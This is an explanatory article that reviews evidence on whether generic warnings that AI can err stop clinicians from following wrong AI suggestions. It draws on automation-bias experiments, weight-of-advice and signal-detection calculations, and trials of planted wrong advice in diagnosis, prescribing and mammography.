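# Do general warnings that AI can be wrong stop clinicians from following wrong AI advice?

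## What the warnings say and how their effect is measured

Clinicians now read the output of artificial intelligence (AI) in their routine work. Software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram or prints an interpretation on a heart tracing. Chatbots answer clinical questions using large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. These systems are all sometimes wrong, and their makers often attach a caution. A general warning is a statement that an AI system can be wrong, worded the same for every case and without identifying which outputs are wrong. Its value depends on whether it leads clinicians to adopt fewer wrong suggestions and whether it also leads them to reject right ones.

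Suppose a doctor asks ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, about a patient with chest pain. ChatGPT gives a fluent argument for the wrong diagnosis, and a line beneath it reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The doctor already knew that the answer could be wrong, and the warning gives no information about whether this one is.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) reported a similar experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, using prescribing alerts instead of a chatbot and 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree instead of doctors. The students prescribed for fictional patients, and in some scenarios the software showed a false alert about a safe medicine. The researchers had told them beforehand that the alerts were "highly accurate, but occasionally have been incorrect", and that they should always check the built-in drug reference,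 which they could open from the alert. Students left out the safe medicine in 64% of the scenarios with a false alert, compared with 7% when the software gave no alerts. Because every student received the caution, the experiment shows that many errors still occur after a warning, but not how many the warning prevented.

### The forms a warning takes

The most familiar form is a fixed line under a chatbot's answer. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) showed the ChatGPT line above to medical students in a randomised trial, reported in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*. An earlier version read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts" and did not tell users to check anything. Willison quoted it in *ChatGPT should include inline tips* and judged it inadequate. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* adds that the chatbot can sound confident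 when it is wrong, but a user has to look for that page.

Other tools present the caution once, as a condition of use. By continuing to use BiliTool, a clinical calculator that involves no AI, users agree that it does not replace professional judgement and that they should confirm its information elsewhere. A caution can also appear on each report. The manual for the *MAC 5000 System*, an electrocardiograph (a machine that records the heart's electrical activity), describes a setting that prints the word "Unconfirmed" on tracings that no physician has confirmed. Other cautions appear in the instructions for use. In a note near the front of the *HP M1700 Physician guide* (1994), Hewlett-Packard asks for a qualified physician to review every computerised reading.

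These wordings differ in meaning. ChatGPT's line combines a claim about the system with an instruction. "Unconfirmed" means only that no physician has signed off yet, which would be true even of a perfect reading. Some texts are mostly about who is responsible. A 2025 footer on OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians, described it as an "experimental technology demonstrator" that gives no medical advice, and did not mention error. The US clearance text for MammoScreen 4, software that scores mammograms for signs of cancer, describes the outputs as "complementary information" and leaves the decision to the medical professional, according to the copy that Innolitics hosts. Makers have legal as well as clinical reasons for such language. Because the wordings differ, a trial of one is weak evidence about another, and a trial of ChatGPT's line cannot separate the effect of the claim from the effect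 of the instruction.

Unlike a general warning, a stated error rate gives the frequency of mistakes, such as one misread scan in ten. A case-specific cue signals doubt about a single output, for instance with a low certainty score beside a diagnosis. Training teaches clinicians, over minutes or hours, how these systems fail and how to check them. Experiments sometimes combine these measures. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a registered trial from Lahore University of Management Sciences, pairs a stated baseline accuracy with colour-coded confidence signals on each case, so even a clear benefit there would not be evidence that a general warning works.

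### Kinds of error

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice in place of one's own checking and judgement. It leads to commission errors, in which people act on wrong automated advice, and omission errors, in which they miss something because the automated aid did not flag it. Lyell and colleagues gave students the chance to make both errors in every scenario with faulty decision support. The software warned against a safe medicine and gave no alert for another that was dangerous for that patient. Leaving out the safe medicine was a commission error, and prescribing the dangerous one was an omission error.

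Commission errors affect real patients. The review *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a mistaken computer reading of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, with unnecessary drug treatment in 10%. A general warning is probably less likely to prevent omission errors, because the screen shows no suggestion for the clinician to doubt.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines a commission error more narrowly than Lyell and colleagues do, as following wrong advice while holding clinical information that contradicts it. Researchers who use this definition have to establish what the clinician knew, whereas Lyell and colleagues needed only the prescription. The broader definition suits research on warnings better, because "check important info" is addressed to clinicians who have not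 yet looked anything up.

Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and it covers both commission and omission errors if the absence of an alert counts as advice. Underreliance is rejecting correct advice. It is easier to overlook because the patient gets the decision the clinician would have made without the software, and nobody records that as an AI error.

### Reader studies and vignette studies

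One of the two main kinds of relevant experiment is the reader study, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of images with or without AI output. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The suggested category was correct for the first 10, to establish the system's credibility, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. The researchers had made up the supposed AI's suggestions, so they controlled which ones were wrong.

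In a vignette study, participants decide on written patient cases. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians were offered unaltered advice, and the other half were offered advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial. The final scores therefore combine the decisions of physicians who read the bad advice with those of some who never saw it.

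Wrong advice in such a study has to be plausible enough to tempt a competent reader and still be definitely wrong. For *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, the researchers had GPT-4 draft the cases, compared the diagnoses with a textbook, and asked a physician to verify that each recommendation was correct or incorrect as intended. Kıyak and colleagues instead used three vignettes that each fitted two diagnoses, and the advice always argued for the one the student had not chosen. This design measures willingness to switch, but a switch can't be scored as a mistake because both diagnoses fit.

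### What to measure

Researchers can count how often participants accept wrong advice, how often they accept right advice, and how often the final decision is correct. They can also measure how far each participant moves towards the advice. For this they use what psychologists call the judge-advisor procedure: the participant gives a numerical estimate, sees the advice, and gives a final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance that the participant moved:

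weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

The weight of advice measures how far someone moves from their first estimate towards the advice they receive. If a doctor puts the chance of a blood clot in the lung at 20%, an AI system puts it at 60%, and the doctor then settles on 30%, the weight of advice is (30 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.25. A value of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it fully. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, few of whom were making anything like a clinical decision. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good.

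The measure is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero. *Belief Revision and Delusions* dropped 2.33% of answers for this reason. A mean may also look like steady compromise when people are using a mixture of strategies, as Soll and Larrick pointed out (cited in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*). If three doctors in ten adopt the advice completely and seven ignore it, the mean is 0.3, the same as if all ten had moved 30% of the way towards the advice.

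When people choose between two diagnoses, they can't move partway toward the AI's advice, so each decision scores 0 or 1 and the mean is the share of people who switched. Kıyak and colleagues reported a mean of 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.36, almost exactly what 15% ones and 85% zeros would produce. They compared this mean with an average of 0.30 from earlier research and concluded that students underweight AI advice. That comparison is weaker than it appears, because the earlier average comes from partial movements in numerical estimates.

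Most importantly, the weight of advice is calculated the same way whether the advice was right or wrong, so it can't show whether a warning that changed clinicians' behaviour also improved it. Suppose the clinician's first diagnosis differs from the AI's suggestion in 100 cases, and the AI is right in 60 of them and the clinician in the other 40.

| Situation | Right suggestions accepted (of 60) | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 40) | Correct final decisions (of 100) |
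|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Warning makes clinicians warier of all advice | 18 | 12 | 46 |
| Warning makes clinicians better at spotting wrong advice | 30 | 12 | 58 |

A researcher who counted only how often clinicians accepted wrong advice would see the same fall, from 20 to 12, under both warnings, and would report success for the one that led to four fewer correct diagnoses. Blanket wariness raises the clinician's threshold for accepting any advice, right or wrong. The better result in the last row requires discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong. Wariness alone can help when the AI is poor. If the AI were right in only 40 of the 100 disagreements, the same drop in acceptance, from 50% to 30% of all suggestions, would raise correct decisions from 50 to 54.

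Trust ratings are a less direct measure of the outcome. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of health professionals and found that clinicians' initial attitudes towards AI generally predicted how often they accepted its recommendations. But that finding compares people who started with different views. It doesn't show that a warning that lowers a clinician's trust rating will change what that clinician prescribes. Even if it did, clinicians would accept less of both the right and the wrong advice unless they also got better at telling the two apart.

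Final accuracy is the outcome most directly relevant to patients, and 33 of the 45 studies measured it. But accuracy alone can hide two opposite effects that cancel out. Jackson and colleagues recommend measuring attitudes, actions and performance together, which only five of the studies did. Thirteen studies analysed correct and incorrect advice separately.

### The ideal test

A decisive trial would randomly assign practising clinicians to work without AI, with AI and no warning, or with the same AI and a warning. Both AI groups would see the same suggestions, some right and some wrong, on cases with an agreed answer. The difference between these two groups' results would be the effect of the warning, which the researchers would report separately for right and wrong suggestions.

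A group without AI shows how often clinicians make mistakes unaided. In the experiment by Lyell and colleagues, students missed the dangerous medicine in 78% of scenarios where faulty software failed to flag it and in 49% of scenarios with no decision support, so only the difference of 29 percentage points is attributable to the software. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomised 111 novice medical students to misleading AI explanations, correct ones or none. Misleading explanations lowered accuracy, and correct ones brought no significant gain over none. Comparing only the two kinds of explanation would not have shown this. The researchers did not randomise whether students received a warning.

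Asking participants for an answer before showing them the AI's advice lets researchers see who switched, but it may also change how participants use the advice. Jackson and colleagues cite one study in which clinicians performed better when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own assessment. If the AI is wrong much more often in the experiment than in practice, participants may also learn to distrust it from the cases themselves, so the warning may have little further effect.

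The trial would also have to be large. Lyell and colleagues calculated that they needed 120 participants to detect a 25-point difference in errors, with each participant serving as their own comparison. Bailey and colleagues found a 5-point gap between neutral and unflattering descriptions of an advisor. If a warning shifted clinical decisions by a similar amount, the trial would need roughly 25 times as many participants, because the required sample size grows with the inverse square of the effect. A null result from a few dozen doctors could not rule out an effect of that size.

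Only two of the 45 studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues took place in real clinical settings, and only one followed decisions over time. Researchers cannot plant wrong advice in the care of real patients, but a hospital could randomise which clinicians see the warning line in software it already uses. Experts could then review the cases where the software turns out to have been wrong, along with a sample where it was right. Over some months, such a trial would also detect habituation, in which people pay less attention to a message they see repeatedly. A single session with six vignettes cannot detect this.

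## Why a general caution can leave individual decisions unchanged

A clinician can judge an AI suggestion by how convincing it looks and by how often the system is wrong overall. A general warning bears only on the overall error rate, because it appears beside right and wrong suggestions alike. Suppose a doctor thinks a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, then raises her estimate to 15% after reading the warning. The odds of error rise by the same factor, a little over three, whether she finds a suggestion shaky or compelling. She now has a reason to be more careful with every suggestion, but no new reason to reject one rather than another.

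A uniform caution can, by itself, change how readily clinicians accept AI advice, but it can't improve their discrimination, meaning their ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. This distinction comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people can tell two kinds of thing apart from how readily they report seeing one of them. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using the theory to study people who look for errors in AI output. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied it to advice-taking. They use the rates at which people follow correct and incorrect advice to calculate a measure of discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), and a measure of the general tendency to accept or reject advice.

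### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An AI system gives a suggestion in each of 100 cases and is wrong in 15. Unwarned clinicians adopt 90% of the right suggestions and 60% of the wrong ones. When they do not adopt a suggestion, they work the case out themselves and may still arrive at the AI's answer. They then reach the correct answer 70% of the time if the suggestion was right and 50% of the time if it was wrong.

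The model treats the convincingness of suggestions as two overlapping bell curves of equal width, with the curve for right suggestions centred higher. Clinicians adopt whatever lies above their threshold. A normal table converts the 90% into 1.28 standard deviations and the 60% into 0.25, so

d′ = 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03

and the centres of the two curves are about one standard deviation apart. Now suppose that a general warning raises the threshold by 0.25 standard deviations and leaves the curves where they are. The two figures become 1.03 and 0.00, which correspond to adopting about 85% of right suggestions and 50% of wrong ones.

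| Per 100 cases | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions adopted (of 85) | 76.5 | 72.2 |
| Wrong suggestions adopted (of 15) | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| Errors from adopting wrong suggestions | 9.00 | 7.52 |
| Errors after setting wrong suggestions aside | 3.00 | 3.74 |
| Errors after setting right suggestions aside | 2.55 | 3.85 |
| Total errors | 14.55 | 15.11 |

Per 100 cases, warned clinicians adopt about 1.5 fewer wrong suggestions and about 4.3 fewer right ones, and their total errors rise by about 0.6. Errors rise even though acceptance falls by ten percentage points for wrong advice and only five for right advice, because the AI gives 85 right suggestions and only 15 wrong ones. The warned clinicians also make slightly more errors than the 15 the AI would have made alone.

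A warning of this kind reduces errors only when

A general caution reduces clinicians' errors overall when it prevents more errors than it causes. It prevents an error when a clinician sets aside wrong advice they would have followed and then decides correctly, and it causes one when a clinician sets aside right advice they would have followed and then decides wrongly.

In the example, the left side is 1.48 × 0.5 = 0.74 and the right side is 4.35 × 0.3 = 1.30. The warning does more good than harm if it prevents fewer than 0.5 / 0.3 ≈ 1.7 right adoptions for each wrong one, and here it prevents 2.9. A stronger warning would raise this ratio. At the unwarned threshold, a tiny increase loses about 2.6 right suggestions per wrong one avoided. Once the threshold has moved a quarter of a standard deviation, a further tiny increase loses 3.3.

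The same warning reduces errors if the AI is wrong more often. With 30 wrong suggestions in 100 and everything else unchanged, clinicians adopt about 3.0 fewer wrong suggestions and 3.6 fewer right ones, and total errors fall by 0.4. The warning breaks even when the AI is wrong about 24% of the time. It also helps if the clinicians are better. If the AI is again wrong in 15 cases, but clinicians who set right advice aside reach the correct answer 90% of the time instead of 70%, errors fall by 0.3 because setting right advice aside now leads to fewer errors. This suggests that a general caution is better suited to experts using a mediocre tool than to novices using a good one.

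The calculation counts every error equally, but a hospital might consider some errors worse than others. If following wrong advice led to needless surgery, while rejecting correct advice led only to a repeat scan, a warning could be worthwhile even if it increased the total number of errors.

### What people's actual rates imply

Berger's group analysed about 41,000 real decisions by 1,229 people across ten datasets. Four datasets were medical, with dermatologists judging skin lesions and endoscopists looking for lesions during colonoscopy. The others covered tasks such as spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with a person's own judgement, the person adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. These rates are much lower than the invented ones above, partly because they exclude cases where the person and the AI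 agreed from the start.

The AI disagreed with participants and was right in 21% of all cases, and it disagreed and was wrong in 13%. On these pooled figures, raising the threshold by the same quarter of a standard deviation would prevent about 0.8 wrong adoptions and lose about 1.8 right ones per 100 cases. Because there were only two options, rejecting right advice meant choosing the wrong answer, so the net result would be about one extra error per 100 cases. This is an extrapolation, since none of this work tested a warning, but the data do show that people can already be too wary of AI advice. Berger and colleagues say that people discriminated poorly between right and wrong advice and also relied on the advice too little.

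The pooled rates give a d′ (a measure of how well people distinguish correct from incorrect AI advice) of only about 0.4. Raising it is difficult even with information about the individual case. In four of the datasets, some participants saw explanations of the AI's judgement, in 16 versions, with no clear overall improvement in discrimination. A fixed warning with no information about the case seems unlikely to do better, unless it makes people check other information.

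### Whether a caution prompts checking

The best reply to the threshold argument is that many warnings contain an instruction. "Check important info" doesn't itself help a clinician tell right suggestions from wrong ones, but it may lead the clinician to open a drug reference, which provides evidence that does.

A warning can reduce errors by prompting clinicians to check suggestions. If, in the invented example, it leaves the threshold unchanged but makes clinicians look up one in five of the suggestions they were about to adopt, in a reference that is always right, they catch 1.8 of the 9 wrong suggestions and keep all the right ones. Total errors fall from 14.55 to 12.75. This takes about 17 look-ups per 100 cases, or between nine and ten for each error prevented, because the warning does not identify which suggestions need checking. Clinicians who check the suggestions that look doubtful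 will prevent more errors per look-up if those suggestions are more often wrong, but they will miss fluent and plausible mistakes.

Some evidence suggests that people judge AI answers better when they have material to check them against. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with the help of prepared answers from a fictional language model. Adding clickable sources helped participants distinguish between correct and incorrect answers, as they relied more on the correct ones and less on the incorrect ones. Adding an explanation increased reliance on both, so it mostly made participants more willing to accept an answer whether or not it was correct. Participants relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies than when it didn't. These features all varied with the answer, so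 a reader who opened a source or noticed a contradiction learned something about that particular answer.

The most direct test among the general public gives some support to the idea that a fixed caution can produce a similar benefit. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, recruited 400 online participants for two kinds of task: logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT) and estimates of how many beans were in a jar. Participants answered alone, saw advice written by GPT-4o, and answered again. For one randomly chosen group, every piece of advice ended with the same reminder to verify the information, "as I may not have complete information about your context".

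On the LSAT questions, when suggestions differed from their own answers, participants without the disclaimer adopted 66% of right suggestions and 56% of wrong ones. Those with the disclaimer adopted 71% and 44%. Bo and colleagues summarise this as a ratio of right to wrong adoption, which rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). That ratio is an imperfect measure of discrimination because wariness alone can raise it. In the worked example above, it rises from 1.5 to 1.7 while discrimination stays fixed. But here adoption of right suggestions rose while adoption of wrong ones fell, which a pure threshold shift can't produce. Converting the rates to d′ gives an increase from about 0.3 to 0.7. Participants' confidence also fits with better discrimination. In the disclaimer group, it rose less after they adopted wrong advice than after they adopted right advice, a difference the researchers did not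 find under any other condition.

This result is weak evidence. The test used two LSAT questions, and the ratio improved significantly in only one of twelve comparisons across the experiment's interventions, tasks and scoring rules, so the improvement could be due to chance. On the bean task, the disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio. Under the strictest scoring, which counted only near-total adoption of the advice, adoption of bad advice fell from 32% to 21% and adoption of good advice from 47% to 39%. The second drop was not significant, but the pattern fits a general reluctance to follow advice better than an improved ability to tell good advice from bad.

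It is also unclear whether anyone checked the advice more. Of the three interventions tested, the disclaimer had the smallest effect on how long participants spent on it. Participants also had little to check it against, because the researchers had chosen tasks that a search engine would not solve. If the LSAT result is real, participants probably reread the argument more critically in about the same time. Clinicians have references that these participants lacked, but the medical students studied by Lyell and colleagues had a drug reference available and still followed most of the false alerts.

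### Why the threshold may barely move

The worked example assumed that the warning changed the threshold, but even that is uncertain. Signal detection researchers have long found that people adjust their thresholds less than they should when the odds or the stakes change, a pattern known as "sluggish beta". In experiments described in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020), participants running a simulated production line kept responding to a red or green light even when it was unrelated to the state of the system. A clinician who believes a warning may therefore change her behaviour less than that belief justifies. There are five narrower explanations of why a warning might have little effect, or the wrong one, and their different predictions make it possible to distinguish them.

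A radiologist with forty scans waiting may agree that the software makes mistakes and still have no attention left to look for them. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed studies of automation bias and of complacency, in which operators monitor an automated system too little, and concluded that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when several tasks compete for attention, and experts show it as well as novices. If limited attention explains why warnings fail, a warning should help most in a quiet session with a single task and less as the workload grows. Unlike the threshold argument, this explanation also covers omission errors, because clinicians can monitor poorly whether or not a suggestion is on the screen.

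Parasuraman and Manzey wrote in a review that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is strong support for doubting general warnings, but an instruction that reduced commission errors by a sixth, as in the worked example, might still be useful even though it would not have prevented automation bias. The review also covers many kinds of automated aids from before chatbots, in fields such as aviation, where an operator often watches a system continuously instead of reading one answer at a time. Later experiments on pilots and other operators are needed to tell how far the claim extends.

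**Source credibility.** In the judge-advisor model, the person deciding (the judge) gives more weight to an advisor who seems more credible. A caution should lower the advisor's credibility and so make the judge move less towards all of its advice. The further credibility falls, the less the judge should move. The judge has no reason to treat right and wrong advice differently, so the model leads to the same conclusion as the threshold argument and adds a reason for it.

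The model also implies that a warning can do little to reduce the influence of advice on someone who already gives it little weight. Judges usually favour their own opinion, since they know the reasons for it and can see only part of the advisor's. The meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues is at least consistent with this limit, since unflattering descriptions of an advisor lowered the weight of advice by less than flattering ones raised it, though the flattering descriptions may simply have been stronger. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people who disagreed with the AI adopted its wrong answers only 20% of the time, so even a perfect warning could not have lowered that rate by more than 20 percentage points. If this limit matters, a caution should affect people who start out trusting the AI and have no effect on sceptics. A null result among sceptics, which may describe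 the medical students who rarely switched in the trial of ChatGPT's warning, would be weak evidence about how a caution affects an enthusiastic user.

People are especially likely to stop noticing a fixed caution (habituation), because it requires no action, looks the same whether the answer is right or dangerously wrong, and can usually be ignored without harm. Ignoring it may even be sensible, because it can add little information about any one case. Bo and colleagues acknowledged this problem in their own study, where each participant saw at most four disclaimers. They suggested that such messages work best for new users and in short interactions, and that designers might vary where the message appears or show it only when errors are especially likely.

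That remains a hypothesis in their paper, but it predicts that a warning's effect should be largest at the first few exposures, shrink with use, and partly return when the wording or appearance changes. Short trials could therefore mislead in either direction. An unfamiliar caution shown to new users will look more effective than it would after six months on a ward, while a familiar one shown to people who have used the chatbot for years may fail from the first case because they stopped reading it long ago. Field data on clinicians who override routine alerts suggest that the worry about familiar warnings is realistic, but those alerts, unlike a general caution, are at least about a particular patient.

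Most clinicians who use AI know that it makes mistakes, so they may learn nothing from a general warning even if they read it carefully. New information about accuracy may also leave a decision unchanged. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), a study of AI-assisted lie detection, includes a model in which a person switches to the AI's answer only if she believes that the AI is more accurate than she is. News about the AI's accuracy then matters only if it changes her mind about which of them is more accurate. Suppose a junior doctor thinks she is right 70% of the time and has assumed that the AI is right 95% of the time. Learning that the AI is actually right 85% of the time should correct her belief without changing any of her decisions, since she would still think the AI is more accurate than she is.

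This account can be hard to distinguish from habituation, since both predict a null result in experienced users. One test is to redesign the warning, which should restore some of its effect if people had stopped noticing the old one, but not if they had always known what it contained. Researchers could also ask participants to estimate the AI's error rate before and after the warning. If the estimates don't change, the warning gave them no new information. If the estimates change but the decisions don't, the model of switching is a better explanation. A stated error rate is more likely to be new information than "can make mistakes", because it can contradict a specific belief.

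**Candour.** A warning might also raise trust. People tend to think well of an advisor who admits to limitations, and some may respond to software in the same way. The threshold for accepting advice would then fall, and clinicians would adopt more suggestions, both right and wrong. This is the only one of the five accounts in which the warning increases overreliance.

There is little evidence that a disclaimer increases trust in AI advice. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, collected 378 ratings of short advisory texts from 52 people, varying the placement of a disclaimer and leaving it out of some texts. One respondent wrote that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence, and Todkar reports similar reactions from some others. These remarks show that some people interpret a disclaimer this way, but not that it raised trust on average,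 and the survey recorded no decisions. The numerical results are also hard to use. Participants rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them, but those who had seen no disclaimer gave an average of 3.12 out of 5, against 3.26 for a prominent banner at the top, so the question evidently measured something other than the disclaimer's influence.

The experiment by Bo and colleagues is a somewhat better test because its disclaimer was in the first person, much like an admission by the chatbot. Compared with the control group, participants who saw it rated the advice as less helpful and no more accurate. On the LSAT questions, they adopted slightly more of the right advice, which fits the candour account, but that difference was not significant, and they adopted less of the wrong advice. A large candour effect would have increased adoption of both right and wrong advice.

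## How often clinicians follow wrong AI advice when they already know it can err

Most people who use AI in health care probably know that it makes mistakes, yet clinicians still follow wrong AI advice in many experiments. The researchers did not randomly assign warnings, so their results measure how often this happens but not how much a warning would reduce it.

### What users say they know

Almeshari, Asiri and colleagues (2026), in *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students*, surveyed 435 students training for health professions in Saudi Arabia. 75% acknowledged that large language models can give inaccurate information. Only 18% had attended formal training on the models, so at least 57% of the sample acknowledged the risk without having had such training. 87% agreed that the models are useful for students and educators, so at least 62% considered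 them both useful and fallible.

The students had a median age of 21, and the survey excluded practising professionals who were no longer enrolled, so applying the figure to doctors is an inference, though a fairly safe one. A bigger limitation is that agreeing that AI can err doesn't show how often a student expects it to. A student who expects one wrong answer in 500 and a student who expects one in five can both agree that errors happen, but they would presumably check answers at very different rates.

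### Physicians with 20 hours of training

In a trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues tested physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes for the six cases and could also use conventional diagnostic resources. The trial first appeared as the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, and NEJM AI published it in 2026.

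Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. Participants with unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% on average, and those whose suggestions contained errors in half of the cases scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference reported in the preprint was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the group with unaltered suggestions and 76.1% in the group with errors.

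These averages understate the effect of a wrong suggestion because they include the three cases without errors. If the two groups did equally well on those cases, the gap of about 14 points in leading diagnoses becomes about 29 points on the altered cases. Some participants never consulted ChatGPT, so the gap was probably even larger among physicians who read the errors. But the comparison group received correct suggestions instead of none, so some of the gap could come from that help rather than harm from the errors.

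The trial shows that trained physicians still did much worse when the AI's suggestions were wrong. It doesn't show that the course failed, because both groups had taken it and untrained physicians might have done even worse. A one-sentence warning is unlikely to protect physicians better than 20 hours of teaching, although it has the advantage of being on the screen when they decide.

Jackson and colleagues' review of 45 studies also found little evidence that knowledge of AI protects clinicians. Very few of the studies examined the question, and in those that did, such knowledge either had no effect on clinicians' performance or made it worse. With so few studies, this is only weak evidence that the knowledge is useless.

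### How many of the errors come from the AI

Doctors sometimes reach the same wrong diagnosis as the AI without seeing its advice. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured how often this happened by generating AI suggestions in every consultation and hiding them in some.

Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with a language model playing a patient from one of 40 deliberately difficult cases. An AI assistant followed the conversation and proposed diagnoses. The doctors saw its proposals in 140 randomly selected consultations and worked without them in the other 120. The doctor's first diagnosis matched a wrong suggestion in 29 of the 51 consultations where it was displayed and 19 of the 47 where it was hidden. At the rate for hidden suggestions, about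 21 of the 29 matches would have occurred without the display, so the AI may have caused about eight.

Even those eight are uncertain, because the difference between the conditions was not statistically significant (P = 0.09). The confidence interval for the adjusted difference runs from 3 percentage points fewer matches to 37 more, so the data are consistent with anything from no overreliance to a great deal of it.

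The counts in the paper also allow the same comparison for consultations in which the assistant was right:

| Assistant's suggestion | Doctor matched it when hidden | Doctor matched it when displayed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) | 18 points |
| Wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) | 16 points |

Displaying a suggestion raised agreement by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. If that pattern is real, the doctors moved towards the assistant's suggestions without telling good ones from bad. A warning that halved this effect for both right and wrong suggestions would prevent about four wrong matches in 140 such consultations and lose about eight right ones. The assistant was useful on balance, as the adjusted share of consultations in which the doctor's list of up to three diagnoses included the correct one rose from 62.3% to 74.6%.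 The researchers describe the work as a stress test, not an estimate of routine practice, and the paper's affiliations include Medsys AI, the assistant's maker.

Another way to isolate the AI's influence is to have clinicians answer before seeing its advice, then count the right answers they give up. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did this with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, saw an AI system's answer and passages from the medical texts it cited, and answered again. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in the 48 decisions where the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer 17 times, or 35%. When the physician had been wrong and the AI was right, the physician switched to the right answer 64% of the time.

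These physicians therefore distinguished good advice from bad, and their rates give a d′ of about 0.7, compared with about 0.4 in the pooled data from Berger and colleagues. But when the AI contradicted their correct answers, they gave up about a third of them. The researchers' invitation had not mentioned that some of the AI's answers were wrong, so a warning might have added more here than among the trained physicians in Pakistan.

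Radiologists were misled at a similar rate in a study by Pesapane and colleagues, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. They followed deliberately wrong AI advice in 65 of 180 readings (36%) when they saw it before making their own reading, and revised their reading towards it in 61 of 180 (34%) when they saw it after.

### Cancers that the software does not mark

In breast screening, harmful AI errors are often failures to mark a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a 2026 University of Nottingham experiment in which ten readers interpreted mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with a commercial tool that marked suspicious regions. The tool had failed to mark 14 of the 40 cancers among the 60 cases.

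On those 14 cancers, the median reader's sensitivity (the share of cancers caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to five or six. Inexperience doesn't explain the drop, because the readers had a median of 14 years' experience, according to *Automation bias in action*, a meeting abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues that appears to describe the same experiment.

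Eye-tracking cameras showed that when the tool had missed a cancer, readers fixated on points in the image slightly less often with AI than without (0.44 times a second, down from 0.47), and each fixation was slightly shorter. These changes are small compared with the 32-point fall in sensitivity. Readers may also have seen a suspicious area but dismissed it because the tool had not marked it.

However, the readers did not simply follow the tool. On 14 mammograms without cancer that the tool had wrongly marked, their specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly did not call back, rose from 21% to 39%. Readers who become less willing to call women back catch fewer cancers and raise fewer false alarms. The tool may have had that effect, but every reader did the unaided round first, so something else about the second round could have contributed. The 32-point drop therefore does not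 isolate the effect of a missing mark.

A general warning could prevent such misses only if it made readers search every unmarked image more thoroughly, which would take extra time on thousands of normal mammograms.

### Two experiments from 2021

Clinicians deferred to wrong advice before chatbots became common. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with written findings and a diagnosis. Two of the eight diagnoses were wrong. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers labelled it as coming from either an AI system or an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice sharply lowered accuracy under both labels, and accuracy did not differ significantly between them. Among the internal and emergency physicians, 42% accepted both wrong diagnoses and 17% rejected both.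 Among the radiologists, 28% accepted both and 28% rejected both.

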